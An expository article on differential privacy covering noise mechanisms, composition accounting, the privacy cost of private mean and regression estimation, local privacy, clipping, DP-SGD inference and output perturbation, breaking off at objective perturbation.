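# Noise added for privacy in estimation and learning, and its relation to noisy gradient descent and generalisation

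## Differential privacy and why it requires noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for computing on personal records without revealing much about any one person. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. The standard applies to the procedure that produces an answer, not to the dataset or the answer itself. A procedure meets it if removing or changing any one person's record would barely change the probability of any particular answer. The US Census Bureau uses differential privacy for maps of commuting, and Apple uses it for statistics on emoji (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025, *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*).

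Algorithms usually achieve differential privacy by adding random noise. In machine learning, they mostly add it during training, which makes private training a kind of noisy gradient descent. Researchers also study noisy gradient descent for reasons unrelated to privacy. A procedure that depends little on any one record also tends to do about as well on new data as on the data it has already used.

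### What an exact average gives away

Suppose a firm with 99 employees publishes its average salary, 50,000. It then hires one more person and publishes the new average, 50,300. Neither average alone reveals anyone's salary, but anyone who has both can compute the newcomer's salary as 100 × 50,300 − 99 × 50,000 = 80,000.

Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives a medical version. An employer that pays for health benefits may see how many staff are in cancer treatment, and may notice that the count rose on the day a particular person joined. The attack also works on a single date. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, describes an analyst who asks how many people in a dataset have some trait, and then how many have it and are not 84-year-old jazz saxophonists.

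Removing names from a dataset fails to protect privacy because outsiders can match the remaining data against other sources. Encrypted computation protects the inputs, but the output can still reveal information about them. Approximate answers give only limited protection. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003 that someone who collects enough answers can reconstruct almost the entire dataset if the answers are accurate enough. Any useful release therefore reveals something about the data, and the practical problem is to measure how much.

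### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. For some authors, including Vadhan and Steinke, this means that one record has a different value and the size stays the same (replacement). For others, including Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) in *How to DP-fy ML*, it means that one dataset has an extra record (addition or removal). The choice changes constants. For example, replacing a person in a table of counts can lower one count by 1 and raise another by 1, a total change of 2, while adding a person only raises one count by 1.

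A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

The pair can be swapped, so the bound holds in both directions. With δ = 0 the guarantee is called "pure" differential privacy, and if ε is also 0, the output cannot depend on the data. For small ε, e^ε is close to 1 + ε. Ponomareva and colleagues report that people usually choose ε below 1 for simple database statistics and accept values up to about 10 in deep learning.

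Differential privacy limits the ratio of the two probabilities because, as Vadhan shows, the simpler limit on their difference is inadequate on its own. Consider a procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record. Replacing one record changes the output with probability only 1/n, so the procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it always exposes someone. A limit on the difference well below 1/n would rule this procedure out, but it would also force any permitted procedure to give nearly the same answer on all datasets. The definition therefore relies mainly on the ratio, and δ has to be much smaller than 1/n.

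The ratio also limits what an observer can learn. If someone has prior odds on which of two neighbouring datasets is the real one, a pure ε-private output can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, whatever else that person knows. At ε = 1, even odds can become at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of 73%. An observer can still learn about a person through general facts. If a medical study shows that smokers have more heart disease, a reader who knows that Jane smokes will revise their opinion of her health, but they would have learned nearly the same thing if the study had not included her record.

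The definition of a "record" matters as much as ε. A record may be one training example or everything one user contributed, and a guarantee for single examples is much weaker for a user who supplied hundreds.

### Privacy as a limit on tests

The definition has an equivalent form that is easier to picture. An adversary sees one output and has to decide whether it came from dataset D₀ or from its neighbour D₁. A false alarm is a verdict of D₁ when the truth is D₀; a missed detection is the opposite mistake. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved that a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if every test, on every pair of neighbours, obeys both

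P(false alarm) + e^ε · P(missed detection) ≥ 1 − δ and

e^ε · P(false alarm) + P(missed detection) ≥ 1 − δ.

Larry Wasserman and Shuheng Zhou had already proved that pure privacy implies these inequalities. No adversary can make both errors rare, whatever test or computing power it uses. If the two error rates are equal, each must be at least (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε), which gives the following figures when δ is negligible.

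| ε | Largest probability ratio, e^ε | Lowest equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 47.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 26.9% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 11.9% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.67% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.005% |

At ε = 0.1, the adversary can do barely better than a coin toss, which errs half the time. At ε = 5 and above, the guaranteed error is close to zero, and *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) concludes that the definition gives no strong protection in this range. This is true of the guarantee, but real attacks may succeed less often than 99% of the time, because the bound covers an adversary who knows every other record and uses the best possible test.

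An audit uses the same inequalities to find a lower bound on ε from measured error rates. As *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes it, the auditor fixes a pair of inputs, often crafted to be easy to tell apart, and estimates how often certain outcomes occur under each. Suppose a test raises false alarms 1% of the time and misses 80% of true cases. The second inequality then requires e^ε ≥ (1 − 0.80)/0.01 = 20 (ignoring δ), so ε is at least 3.0. A developer's claim that ε = 1 would therefore be false, provided that the auditor ran enough trials to estimate the error rates precisely. A low bound is much less informative, because a better test might have given a higher one. Auditors often plot the pairs of error rates from many tests against the region that the claimed ε and δ permit, an approach that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight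 DP Auditing* (2025) sets out.

For an output y, the privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two datasets, ln(P[M(x) = y] / P[M(x′) = y]). Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed that the best test of which dataset produced y compares this ratio, or equivalently the privacy loss, with a threshold. Pure ε-privacy means that the privacy loss never exceeds ε. For (ε, δ)-privacy, it is enough that the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ.

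### Why a deterministic method fails

Suppose M is deterministic and M(x) ≠ M(x′) for some neighbours x and x′. Let S contain only the value M(x). Then P[M(x) ∈ S] = 1 and P[M(x′) ∈ S] = 0, so the definition requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which is false for every δ below 1.

A method without noise can be differentially private only if its answer never changes between neighbouring datasets, which differ in one record. Such a method is useless, because replacing records one at a time can turn any dataset into any other of the same size, so the answer must be the same for all of them. Rounding does not solve this. An average rounded to the nearest thousand usually stays the same when one record changes, but for some pair of neighbours the averages round to different values, and a test can then tell the two datasets apart without error.

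### Sensitivity and the Laplace mechanism

The amount of noise needed depends on how far one record can move the answer. The sensitivity Δ of a numerical function f is the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all pairs of neighbours x and x′. This maximum covers all possible datasets, so it does not depend on the data actually collected. For a mean of n values in [0, 1], replacing a record moves the answer by at most 1/n. The mean of values with no upper limit has infinite sensitivity, so the analyst must first impose a limit, for instance by recording every salary above 200,000 as 200,000.

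The Laplace mechanism publishes f(x) plus noise from the Laplace distribution with scale b = Δ/ε. Its density is proportional to e^(−|z|/b), a sharp peak at zero with exponential tails on both sides. The proof, which the course chapter *Algorithmic Tool* (2021) gives in full, compares the densities of one output y under two neighbours:

density under x / density under x′ = exp( (|y − f(x′)| − |y − f(x)|) / b ).

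By the triangle inequality, the difference in the exponent is at most |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ Δ, so the ratio is at most e^(Δ/b) = e^ε at every y. Summing over any set of outputs preserves this bound, which gives pure ε-differential privacy.

Suppose the mean of 1,000 values in [0, 1] is published at ε = 1. Under replacement, the sensitivity is 0.001, so the Laplace noise has a scale of 0.001 and a standard deviation of √2 × 0.001, or about 0.0014. The error exceeds 0.003 with probability e^(−3), or about 5%. A true mean of 0.420 might be published as 0.421. With ε = 1/1,000, the noise would need a standard deviation of 1.4, even though the mean lies between 0 and 1.

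The same noise makes the subtraction that exposed the new employee's salary too inaccurate to be useful. With salaries capped at 200,000 and about 100 staff, one record moves the average by about 2,000, so at ε = 1 each published average carries Laplace noise of scale 2,000. To recover one salary, the snoop must multiply the two averages by 100 and 99 before subtracting, which also multiplies the noise. The resulting estimate has a standard deviation of about 400,000, twice the range of possible salaries.

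### The Gaussian mechanism

Normal noise is more familiar, but it cannot give pure differential privacy. Far out in the tail of a normal curve, a small shift changes the density by an unlimited factor. The Gaussian mechanism therefore needs δ > 0. The standard calibration, which Mironov (2017) reviews in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, sets the standard deviation to

σ = Δ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, for ε below 1.

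If f returns a vector, Δ here is the largest Euclidean distance between f(x) and f(x′). The Laplace mechanism has to use the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates.

For a single number, normal noise is larger than Laplace noise. With the same 1,000 values, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives σ ≈ 0.0106, while Laplace noise at ε = 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.0028. For long vectors, normal noise is smaller. If each person contributes d values in [0, 1], replacing one person can change the vector of means by up to d/n in total but only √d/n in Euclidean distance. At this δ, the Gaussian mechanism is more accurate from about 15 coordinates upward, and with 10,000 coordinates the Laplace noise on each is about 27 times larger. Models have millions of parameters, which is one reason private training uses normal noise.

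The formula is a convenient upper bound. Steinke derives the exact trade-off from the privacy loss, which for normal noise is itself normally distributed, with mean ρ = Δ²/(2σ²) and variance 2ρ in the worst case. The smallest valid δ for a given ε is

δ = Q((ε − ρ)/√(2ρ)) − e^ε · Q((ε + ρ)/√(2ρ)),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. This holds for every ε. For the mean of 1,000 values at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ it gives σ of about 0.0042.

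Mironov points out that the same (ε, δ) can describe a procedure that reveals the secret outright with probability δ and one whose protection only weakens by degrees in rare cases. So δ is the probability of complete failure for some procedures but not for others. The Gaussian mechanism is of the second kind. Its privacy loss can exceed ε, but very large losses are extremely unlikely, which a single pair (ε, δ) cannot show.

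### Reusing private outputs

Three properties make the definition practical. The first is post-processing, which means that nothing anyone does to a private output can weaken the guarantee unless they go back to the data. This holds because any test on the processed output can also be run on the original output, by processing it first. So if noise pushes a proportion to −0.002, the publisher may report 0.

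Differential privacy also protects groups. Two datasets that differ in k records are connected by k changes of one record each, so a pure ε guarantee for individuals becomes a kε guarantee for groups of k. Mironov's example is a family answering a survey, whose members share income, diet and health. The family is still protected, though less than a single member would be. When δ > 0, the guarantee weakens faster as the group grows. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, note that an (ε, δ) guarantee offers no useful protection once a group's size is on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε, which is about 14 people at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

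The third is composition, the rule for several releases from the same data. If k procedures with independent noise are each ε-private, the probability of a whole list of outputs is the product of the separate probabilities. The ratio between neighbours is then at most (e^ε)^k = e^(kε), so together the releases are kε-private. The δ parameters also add up. The rule still holds if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, which is essential for any algorithm that works in steps. Practitioners divide a total ε, called the privacy budget, among analyses, and a larger share allows a more accurate answer.

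Adding up the ε of each release usually overstates the total privacy loss. Steinke works through the case of k Laplace releases whose true answers all move by the full sensitivity in the same direction. The total loss can reach kε, so addition gives the best possible bound for pure differential privacy. But it reaches kε only if all k noise terms are positive, and for k = 100 the probability of that is below 10⁻³⁰. Typical losses vary in size and sign, so they partly cancel. A definition that tracks the distribution of the loss, and not only its maximum, can therefore give a tighter bound.

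### Rényi differential privacy and zCDP

The tool for this is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions P and Q are:

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α], for α > 1,

where E_Q is the average over outcomes drawn from Q. As α approaches 1 it becomes the average privacy loss, and as α grows without limit it becomes the largest possible loss. Orders in between give rare large losses more or less weight.

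Mironov calls a procedure (α, ε)-Rényi differentially private if this divergence is at most ε for all neighbours. Bun and Steinke ask for one bound at all orders together: a procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP (zero-concentrated differential privacy) if D_α ≤ ρα for every α > 1. Both quantities simply add up over successive releases, including adaptively chosen ones. To return to the usual parameters, an (α, ε)-Rényi guarantee implies (ε + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), δ)-differential privacy for any δ between 0 and 1. Put ρα in place of ε, choose the α that makes the sum smallest, and the result is the conversion for zCDP:

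ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

The Gaussian mechanism fits this definition exactly, with ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). So k Gaussian releases have a total ρ of kΔ²/(2σ²), the same as one release with standard deviation σ/√k. This is as expected, since averaging k noisy copies of the same number leaves noise of exactly that size. To keep the total ρ fixed over k releases, σ must grow as √k, whereas under basic composition the Laplace scale must grow as k.

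Suppose an analyst publishes the mean of the 1,000 values repeatedly, with σ = 0.01 each time. One release has ρ = 0.005, which converts to ε ≈ 0.53 at δ = 10⁻⁶. A hundred releases have ρ = 0.5 and ε ≈ 5.8, only about eleven times as much. This accounting also helps with pure guarantees, because ε-privacy implies ρ-zCDP with ρ = ε²/2. For a hundred releases at ε = 0.1, the total ε is 10 by the basic rule and 5.8 through zCDP. For a thousand releases, the totals are 100 and 21.6.

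Under zCDP, a guarantee of ρ for one person becomes k²ρ for a group of k, because k people can move the answer up to k times as far and ρ depends on the square of that distance. Rényi differential privacy keeps a separate bound for each α, which takes more bookkeeping but can give tighter results for procedures that don't fit zCDP's bound, which is linear in α. The important case is noise added to a random sample of the data, which private training relies on.

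### The vocabulary of learning

A model has adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and a loss ℓ(θ; z) that measures how badly the model does on one example z. For a house-price model, the loss might be the squared difference between the predicted and actual price. The average loss over the n training examples is the empirical risk, or training loss. The expected loss on a fresh example from the same source is the population risk, which the test loss estimates. Training can use only the empirical risk, though the user cares about the population risk.

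The generalisation gap is population risk minus empirical risk. A model with an average loss of 0.02 on its training data and 0.30 on new data has a gap of 0.28, and has probably learned peculiarities of its training examples. Excess risk is how far a model's population risk is above the lowest that any allowed choice of parameters could achieve. A model that ignores its data has a generalisation gap of zero on average, but usually a large excess risk.

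A small gap between a model's training and test performance doesn't prove that the model is private. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?*, a guide on differentialprivacy.org, calls assuming otherwise a common misconception, because generalisation concerns average behaviour, while privacy has to hold for everyone, including outliers. A hospital's model could perform equally well on new patients and those in its training data and still contain one patient's history word for word, because one record among thousands barely changes an average.

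Most training uses gradient descent. The gradient of the empirical risk is the direction in parameter space along which it rises fastest, and the algorithm repeatedly takes a small step the other way:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η · (gradient at θ_t),

where the learning rate η sets the length of the step. Computing the gradient over all n examples is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it at each step from a small random selection, a minibatch. With 60,000 examples and minibatches of 600, a hundred steps make one epoch, roughly one pass through the data.

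To train a model privately, we treat the whole training run as the procedure M and the model's parameters as its output. Each gradient is an average over records, like the average salary, and one record's contribution likewise has no natural limit. DP-SGD, the standard private version of stochastic gradient descent, therefore caps the length of each example's gradient before adding normal noise. Composition then bounds the total privacy loss over all the steps.

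## What privacy costs when estimating a mean or a regression

The usual private average takes three steps. The analyst moves every value outside a chosen range [a, b] to the nearer end of that range, averages the results, and adds Laplace noise of scale (b − a)/(nε). Kamath, Mouzakis and colleagues (2023), in *A Bias-Accuracy-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation*, call this the noisy clipped mean. As an estimate of the population mean, it has an expected squared error of

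(variance of the clipped values)/n + (clipping bias)² + 2(b − a)²/(n²ε²).

The first term is sampling error, which exists even without privacy because n people rarely have exactly the same average as the whole population. Clipping bias is how far clipping shifts the population's mean. The last term is the variance of the privacy noise. A narrower clipping range reduces the noise but increases the bias.

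### One number in a known range

If every value already lies in [0, 1], clipping changes nothing, and the only errors are sampling error and privacy noise. Sampling error has a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√n, which it reaches when half the population has the value 0 and half has 1. That maximum equals the standard deviation of the privacy noise, √2/(nε), when n = 8/ε², which is 8 people at ε = 1, 800 at ε = 0.1 and 80,000 at ε = 0.01.

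Beyond that point the noise soon becomes negligible, because it shrinks as 1/n while sampling error shrinks only as 1/√n. For 1,000 people at ε = 1, the sampling error is 0.0158 and the privacy noise is 0.0014. The two errors are independent, so their squares add, and the total error is 0.0159, less than 1% above the sampling error alone. In a large dataset, the noise reduces accuracy about as much as losing 8/ε² records would.

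### Many numbers at once

Privacy adds much more error when each person contributes many numbers. Suppose each record is a vector of d = 1,000 numbers with Euclidean length at most 1, and the analyst wants the mean vector at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Replacing one person can move the mean by up to 2/n, so the standard formula for the Gaussian mechanism gives noise with a standard deviation of 19.4/n on each coordinate. The whole noise vector has a typical length of √d times that, or 613/n. Sampling error has a typical length of at most 1/√n, regardless of d.

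| People, n | Sampling error (at most) | Privacy noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.061 |
| 100,000 | 0.0032 | 0.0061 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0006 |

With 10,000 people, the privacy noise is six times the sampling error. The two are equal near n = 375,000, and with a million people the sampling error is larger. The sample size at which they are equal is proportional to d/ε², so halving ε quadruples it.

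### The best achievable rates

A better algorithm might need less noise. To find out how well any estimator could do, statisticians use the minimax risk. They take each estimator's expected error on the distribution where it does worst, and the minimax risk is the smallest of these errors. In *The Cost of Privacy*, Cai, Wang and Zhang (2019) define the cost of privacy as the increase in this risk when the estimator must be private.

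For the mean of d coordinates, each with a spread of about σ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the smallest possible expected squared error is, up to a constant factor,

σ² · ( d/n + d² ln(1/δ)/(n²ε²) ).

The term d/n is the classical sampling error. The other term is the error added by privacy, and it grows with the square of the dimension. The lower bound applies when ε is at most 1, δ is somewhat smaller than 1/n, and d is large compared with ln(1/δ). Clipping each coordinate and adding Gaussian noise achieves the optimal rate if the coordinates have known bounds on the order of σ. For unbounded data with means on the order of σ, the privacy term of this method is within a factor of about ln n of optimal.

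In linear regression, the outcome is a weighted sum of d measured variables plus normal noise of variance σ², and the analyst estimates the weights. Cai and colleagues prove that the expected squared error is at least on the order of

σ² · ( d/n + d²/(n²ε²) ),

as long as this is below 1, since they consider only weight vectors of length at most 1. Their private algorithm is a form of noisy gradient descent. It splits the records into separate blocks and uses a fresh block at each step, so that each record influences only one noisy gradient. It matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

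These rates describe how the error scales, but they omit constants that can be large. In the example with 1,000 coordinates, the two terms of the formula for means are equal when the sample has d ln(1/δ)/ε² people, which is about 46,000, but the direct calculation gave 375,000.

Prior knowledge about the mean can reduce the error that privacy adds. If only s of its d coordinates are nonzero, an algorithm can privately select the largest coordinates and set the rest to zero, which replaces d in the error rates with roughly s ln(d/s). With 2,000 coordinates of which 20 are nonzero, that is about 92. Cai and colleagues tried this on 2,000 genetic markers from adults with schizophrenia, comparing patients of average and low IQ, and the error fell as they raised the sample from 50 to 120 people per group. Their lower bound for the sparse case is close to the algorithm's error rate only when δ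 is much smaller than ε and s ln(d/s) is moderate. Whether a private algorithm could achieve a lower error outside that range is an open problem.

### Why an accurate estimate exposes its participants

The lower bounds come from a tracing attack, which tries to tell whether a given person's record went into an estimate. The estimate M gets its information about the true mean μ from the records, so it has to correlate with them. For a candidate record x, the attacker computes the score

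⟨M − μ, x − μ⟩,

the inner product of the estimate's error and the candidate's deviation from the mean. A positive score means that the estimate is off in the candidate's direction. For the purposes of the proof, the attacker knows μ.

Suppose M is the plain average of n vectors with d independent normal coordinates, each of variance σ². An outsider's record is independent of M, so their score averages zero, with a standard deviation of σ²√(d/n). A participant's score averages σ²d/n, which is √(d/n) standard deviations higher. With 100 people and 10,000 measurements on each, the difference is ten standard deviations, and the attacker can identify participants almost without error. Cai and colleagues note that earlier researchers used published summary statistics in this way to infer whether a study had included a person's genetic data.

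Differential privacy rules out a successful attack, and this limits accuracy. If M is unbiased and the data are normal, the participants' expected scores add up to exactly σ²d. Kamath and colleagues derive this kind of identity by differentiating the condition that M equals μ on average: when μ moves, M has to follow, and it can only do so through the records. Now let r be the root-mean-square error of M. An outsider's score has a typical size of at most σr. Under privacy with a small ε and a negligible δ, a participant's expected score can exceed an outsider's by only about εσr. The n participants' scores therefore add up to at most about nεσr, which has to be at least σ²d. It follows that

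r² ≥ σ²d²/(n²ε²), up to a constant.

Cai and colleagues use this argument for regression, where the score multiplies each person's variables by their residual. They extend it to biased estimators by averaging over many possible true weights. For means, they obtain the extra factor ln(1/δ) from fingerprinting codes, which are tables of ±1 entries designed so that anyone who has fairly accurate averages of the columns can identify at least one row that went into them.

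### When each person adds the noise

All of this assumes that a trusted analyst holds the raw data, which is called the central model. In the local model, each person randomises their own record before sending it, so nobody else sees the true value. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Online Local Private Learning with SGD* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google, Apple and Microsoft have built local privacy into products.

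In the earlier example of 1,000 people with yes-or-no values recorded as 1 and 0, and ε = 1, each person now adds Laplace noise of scale 1 to their own report, because the noise must mask a change from 0 to 1. The noise in the average of the 1,000 reports has a standard deviation of √2/√1,000 = 0.045, about 32 times the 0.0014 in the central model. Reducing the local noise to 0.0014 would take a million people.

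Randomised response is a better choice than Laplace noise here. It is Warner's survey technique, meant to reduce evasive answers, and *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2016) traces the local model back to it. Each person gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1, and the opposite answer otherwise. If a share p of the reports is "yes" at ε = 1, the analyst estimates the true share as (p − 0.27)/0.46. The table gives the standard error, including sampling error, for 1,000 people when half the true answers are "yes".

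| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Central model, Laplace noise | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| Local model, randomised response | 0.034 | 0.32 |
| Local model, Laplace noise | 0.047 | 0.45 |

The choice of mechanism also matters for more complicated data. When Duchi and colleagues estimated usage rates for several drugs, their optimal mechanism had about one-fifth the mean squared error of Laplace noise at the same level of privacy.

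Local noise shrinks as 1/√n, the same rate as sampling error, so collecting more data never makes it negligible by comparison. *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates* (2013) showed that for ε below 1, the local model reduces the effective sample size from n to at most about nε². For many problems with d dimensions, it is nε²/d. At ε = 0.5 and d = 1,000, a million people would then give roughly as much information as 250 people without privacy. The local model therefore suits organisations with very many users and simple questions.

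### Choosing where to clip

For data with no natural upper limit, such as salaries, the best cap depends on how much noise privacy requires. Suppose a company with 1,000 staff wants to publish its average salary. Ten people earn 1,000,000 and everyone else earns less than 200,000. A cap of 200,000 lowers the average by 8,000. A cap of 1,000,000 causes no bias but needs five times as much noise. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 283 under the lower cap and 1,414 under the higher one, so the higher cap gives the more accurate figure. At ε = 0.1, these rise to 2,828 and 14,142, and the lower cap is more accurate, with a total error of about 8,500.

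An analyst who hasn't seen the data needs a clipping rule that works for many distributions. Suppose the variance is at most 1, and the analyst knows roughly where the mean is and clips values at a distance R on either side of it. The bias is then at most 1/(4R), and the noise has a standard deviation of √8·R/(nε). The bias bound equals the standard deviation when R is about 0.3√(nε). With n = 1,000 and ε = 1, this R is 9.4 and both quantities are 0.027, compared with a sampling error of 0.032.

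For data with known bounds, the squared error due to privacy falls as 1/n². Here it falls more slowly, because the best range widens as the dataset grows. In the worst case it falls only as 1/(nε), so at a fixed ε it never becomes negligible beside the sampling error. For distributions with lighter tails, the rate is between these two. According to *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates*, the best squared error in the local model falls even more slowly, as 1/√(nε²) for data of bounded variance.

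Kamath and colleagues prove that the trade-off between bias and noise is unavoidable. For small enough δ, if a private estimator has bias at most β on every distribution with variance at most 1, its worst-case squared error is at least on the order of 1/(n²ε²β²). Bias is a particular problem when people combine results, because averaging 50 independent regional estimates makes their noise about seven times smaller but doesn't reduce any bias they share.

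Symmetric distributions are an exception because the errors from clipping their two tails can cancel. Kamath and colleagues construct an unbiased private estimator for these distributions, but it requires δ > 0. They show that under pure differential privacy (δ = 0), no estimator is unbiased, even for normal data with known variance.

In practice, the analyst has to learn a reasonable range from the data, and this step must also be private, because setting the cap at the largest salary would reveal that salary. Cai and colleagues tested a rule that privately estimates the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles and clips values to that range. In simulations with normal data, 20 coordinates and ε = 0.5, it did about as well as a range based on the true spread. They warn that the same quantiles could cause substantial bias with skewed or heavy-tailed data. The ε they report covers only the final estimate,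 so in a real release the analyst would have to divide the privacy budget between choosing the range and computing the mean.

### The link with robust statistics

Clipping is also a standard tool of robust statistics, where it limits how much a few faulty records can change an estimate. Robust statisticians measure this effect by the gross error sensitivity, which is the largest shift that a tiny fraction of bad data can cause, divided by that fraction. It is infinite for the mean of unbounded values and finite for the median of most common distributions. *Convergence Rates for Differentially Private Statistical Estimation* (2012) proves that estimators with a larger gross error sensitivity are harder to approximate privately over a wide class of distributions.

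A robust estimator can still have a large worst-case sensitivity. If 500 people have the value 0 and 501 have the value 1, changing one record can move the median from 1 to 0. On most real datasets, though, changing one record barely moves the median. The 2012 paper therefore uses smoothed sensitivity, a method that adapts the noise to the actual dataset while hiding how much noise that dataset required. The resulting guarantee has δ > 0. The paper shows that under pure privacy, the error must also grow with the range of values that the estimated quantity could take.

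Robust methods can avoid some of the bias from clipping. In a simulated logistic regression under local privacy, Shi and colleagues found that clipping gradients pushed the estimated coefficients above their true values. Mallows weights, which reduce the influence of records with extreme measurements, did not have this effect.

### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval that ignores the privacy noise is too narrow. For 1,000 yes-or-no values at ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.0158 for sampling error and 0.0141 for privacy noise. The textbook 95% interval extends 0.031 on either side of the estimate and would contain the true mean only about 86% of the time. An interval that accounts for the noise must extend 0.042 on either side. Readers can make this correction if the publisher states the distribution of the noise, which does not weaken the privacy guarantee. Clipping bias is harder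 to correct for, because its size depends on the part of the data that clipping hides.

The calculation is more complicated for DP-SGD, which adds noise at every step. Xia, Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analyse the average of all the parameter values that the algorithm visits. Suppose it takes kn steps with minibatches of m records, and adds noise of standard deviation σ₁ to each average gradient. For the simplest case, estimating the mean of bounded data with variance s² under the loss ½(x − θ)², their theorem implies that n times the variance of the result approaches

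s² + s²/(km) + σ₁²/k.

The three terms come from the sampling of people, the random choice of minibatches and the privacy noise. With s = 1, σ₁ = 1, m = 10 and k = 5, they add up to 1 + 0.02 + 0.2 = 1.22, so the standard error is about 10% larger than the classical formula gives.

More steps shrink the last two terms, but each step also uses some of the privacy budget. Xia and colleagues show that the estimate can still be efficient. Each record enters a minibatch with a probability of only m/n, so a single step reveals little about it. If the number of steps grows faster than n but more slowly than n², a constant noise level gives a fixed (ε, δ) guarantee in large datasets, and the extra error from privacy vanishes in the limit. In a finite dataset some of that error remains, so the intervals still have to include it.

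The paper gives two ways to construct confidence intervals. The plug-in method estimates each term of the variance. Random scaling instead divides the error by a measure of how much the parameters fluctuated during training, so the unknown variance cancels. In simulations, intervals from both methods contained the true value about as often as they should. The theory requires a strongly convex loss (one that curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and gradients with bounded sensitivity, so it does not cover neural networks.

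### The 2026 order against noise in US official statistics

In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce told the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis that noise "shall not be used for any statistical product". Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), requires them to prefer coarsening, such as rounding or grouping, and lets them withhold figures only as a last resort. The order names accurate and objective information as a primary objective but does not explain its objection to noise. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) cites concern that noise made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy, and acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce detail, especially for small areas and groups. Critics say the ban worsens the trade-off between privacy and usefulness. Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will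 be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau chose differential privacy for the 2020 census because it kept the statistics more useful than the other methods considered that prevented reconstruction of individual records. Five organisations of data users and researchers predict less privacy, less usable data, or both in the PAA's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). The agencies still have a legal duty of confidentiality, but rounding and grouping without randomness cannot provide differential privacy.

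## Adding noise once, to the fitted model or to its objective

The sensitivity of an average is easy to find from its formula. The effect of one record on the parameters of a regression or a classifier is less obvious, because those parameters are the values that minimise a loss. The two oldest ways to fit such a model privately each draw noise only once. Output perturbation fits the model as usual and then adds noise to its parameters. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the loss and then fits the model without further noise. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009) developed both for classifiers.

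### Output perturbation

The analyst minimises

F(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; zᵢ) + (μ/2)‖θ‖²,

which is the empirical risk plus a penalty on large parameters, known as regularisation. Suppose that each example's loss is convex and that its gradient is never longer than L. The penalty makes F strongly convex: between any two points, its gradient changes by at least μ times the distance between them.

Let θ₁ minimise F, and let θ₂ minimise the objective for a neighbouring dataset with one record replaced. The gradient of F is zero at θ₁. At θ₂ the neighbour's gradient is zero, and the two gradients differ only through one example, which contributes at most L/n to each. The gradient of F at θ₂ is therefore at most 2L/n long. By strong convexity μ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ ≤ 2L/n, so the sensitivity of the fitted model is at most

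2L/(nμ).

Logistic regression, for example, predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of a person's d measurements. If every record has length at most 1, then L = 1. With n = 10,000, μ = 0.01 and d = 20, the sensitivity is 0.02. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard Gaussian formula gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.194 on each parameter, and the noise vector typically has length 0.87. For a person whose record has length 1, this shifts the weighted sum by about 0.19, which changes a predicted probability of 50% to about 45% or 55%.

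If μ stays at 0.01, ten times more data shrinks the noise vector to 0.087, and the same prediction moves by only half a percentage point. But analysts often weaken regularisation as a dataset grows, and if μ falls as 1/√n, the noise vector shrinks only to 0.27.

Chaudhuri and colleagues get pure differential privacy by using noise whose density falls exponentially with the length of the noise vector. The average length of that vector is d times the sensitivity divided by ε. In this example that is 0.80, slightly less than for Gaussian noise. As in the comparison with Laplace noise, Gaussian noise is smaller when there are many parameters. With 2,000 parameters, the length is 8.7 for Gaussian noise and 80 for the noise Chaudhuri and colleagues use.

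### Objective perturbation

Objective perturbation draws a random vector b and releases the exact minimiser of

F(θ) + (1/n) b·θ.

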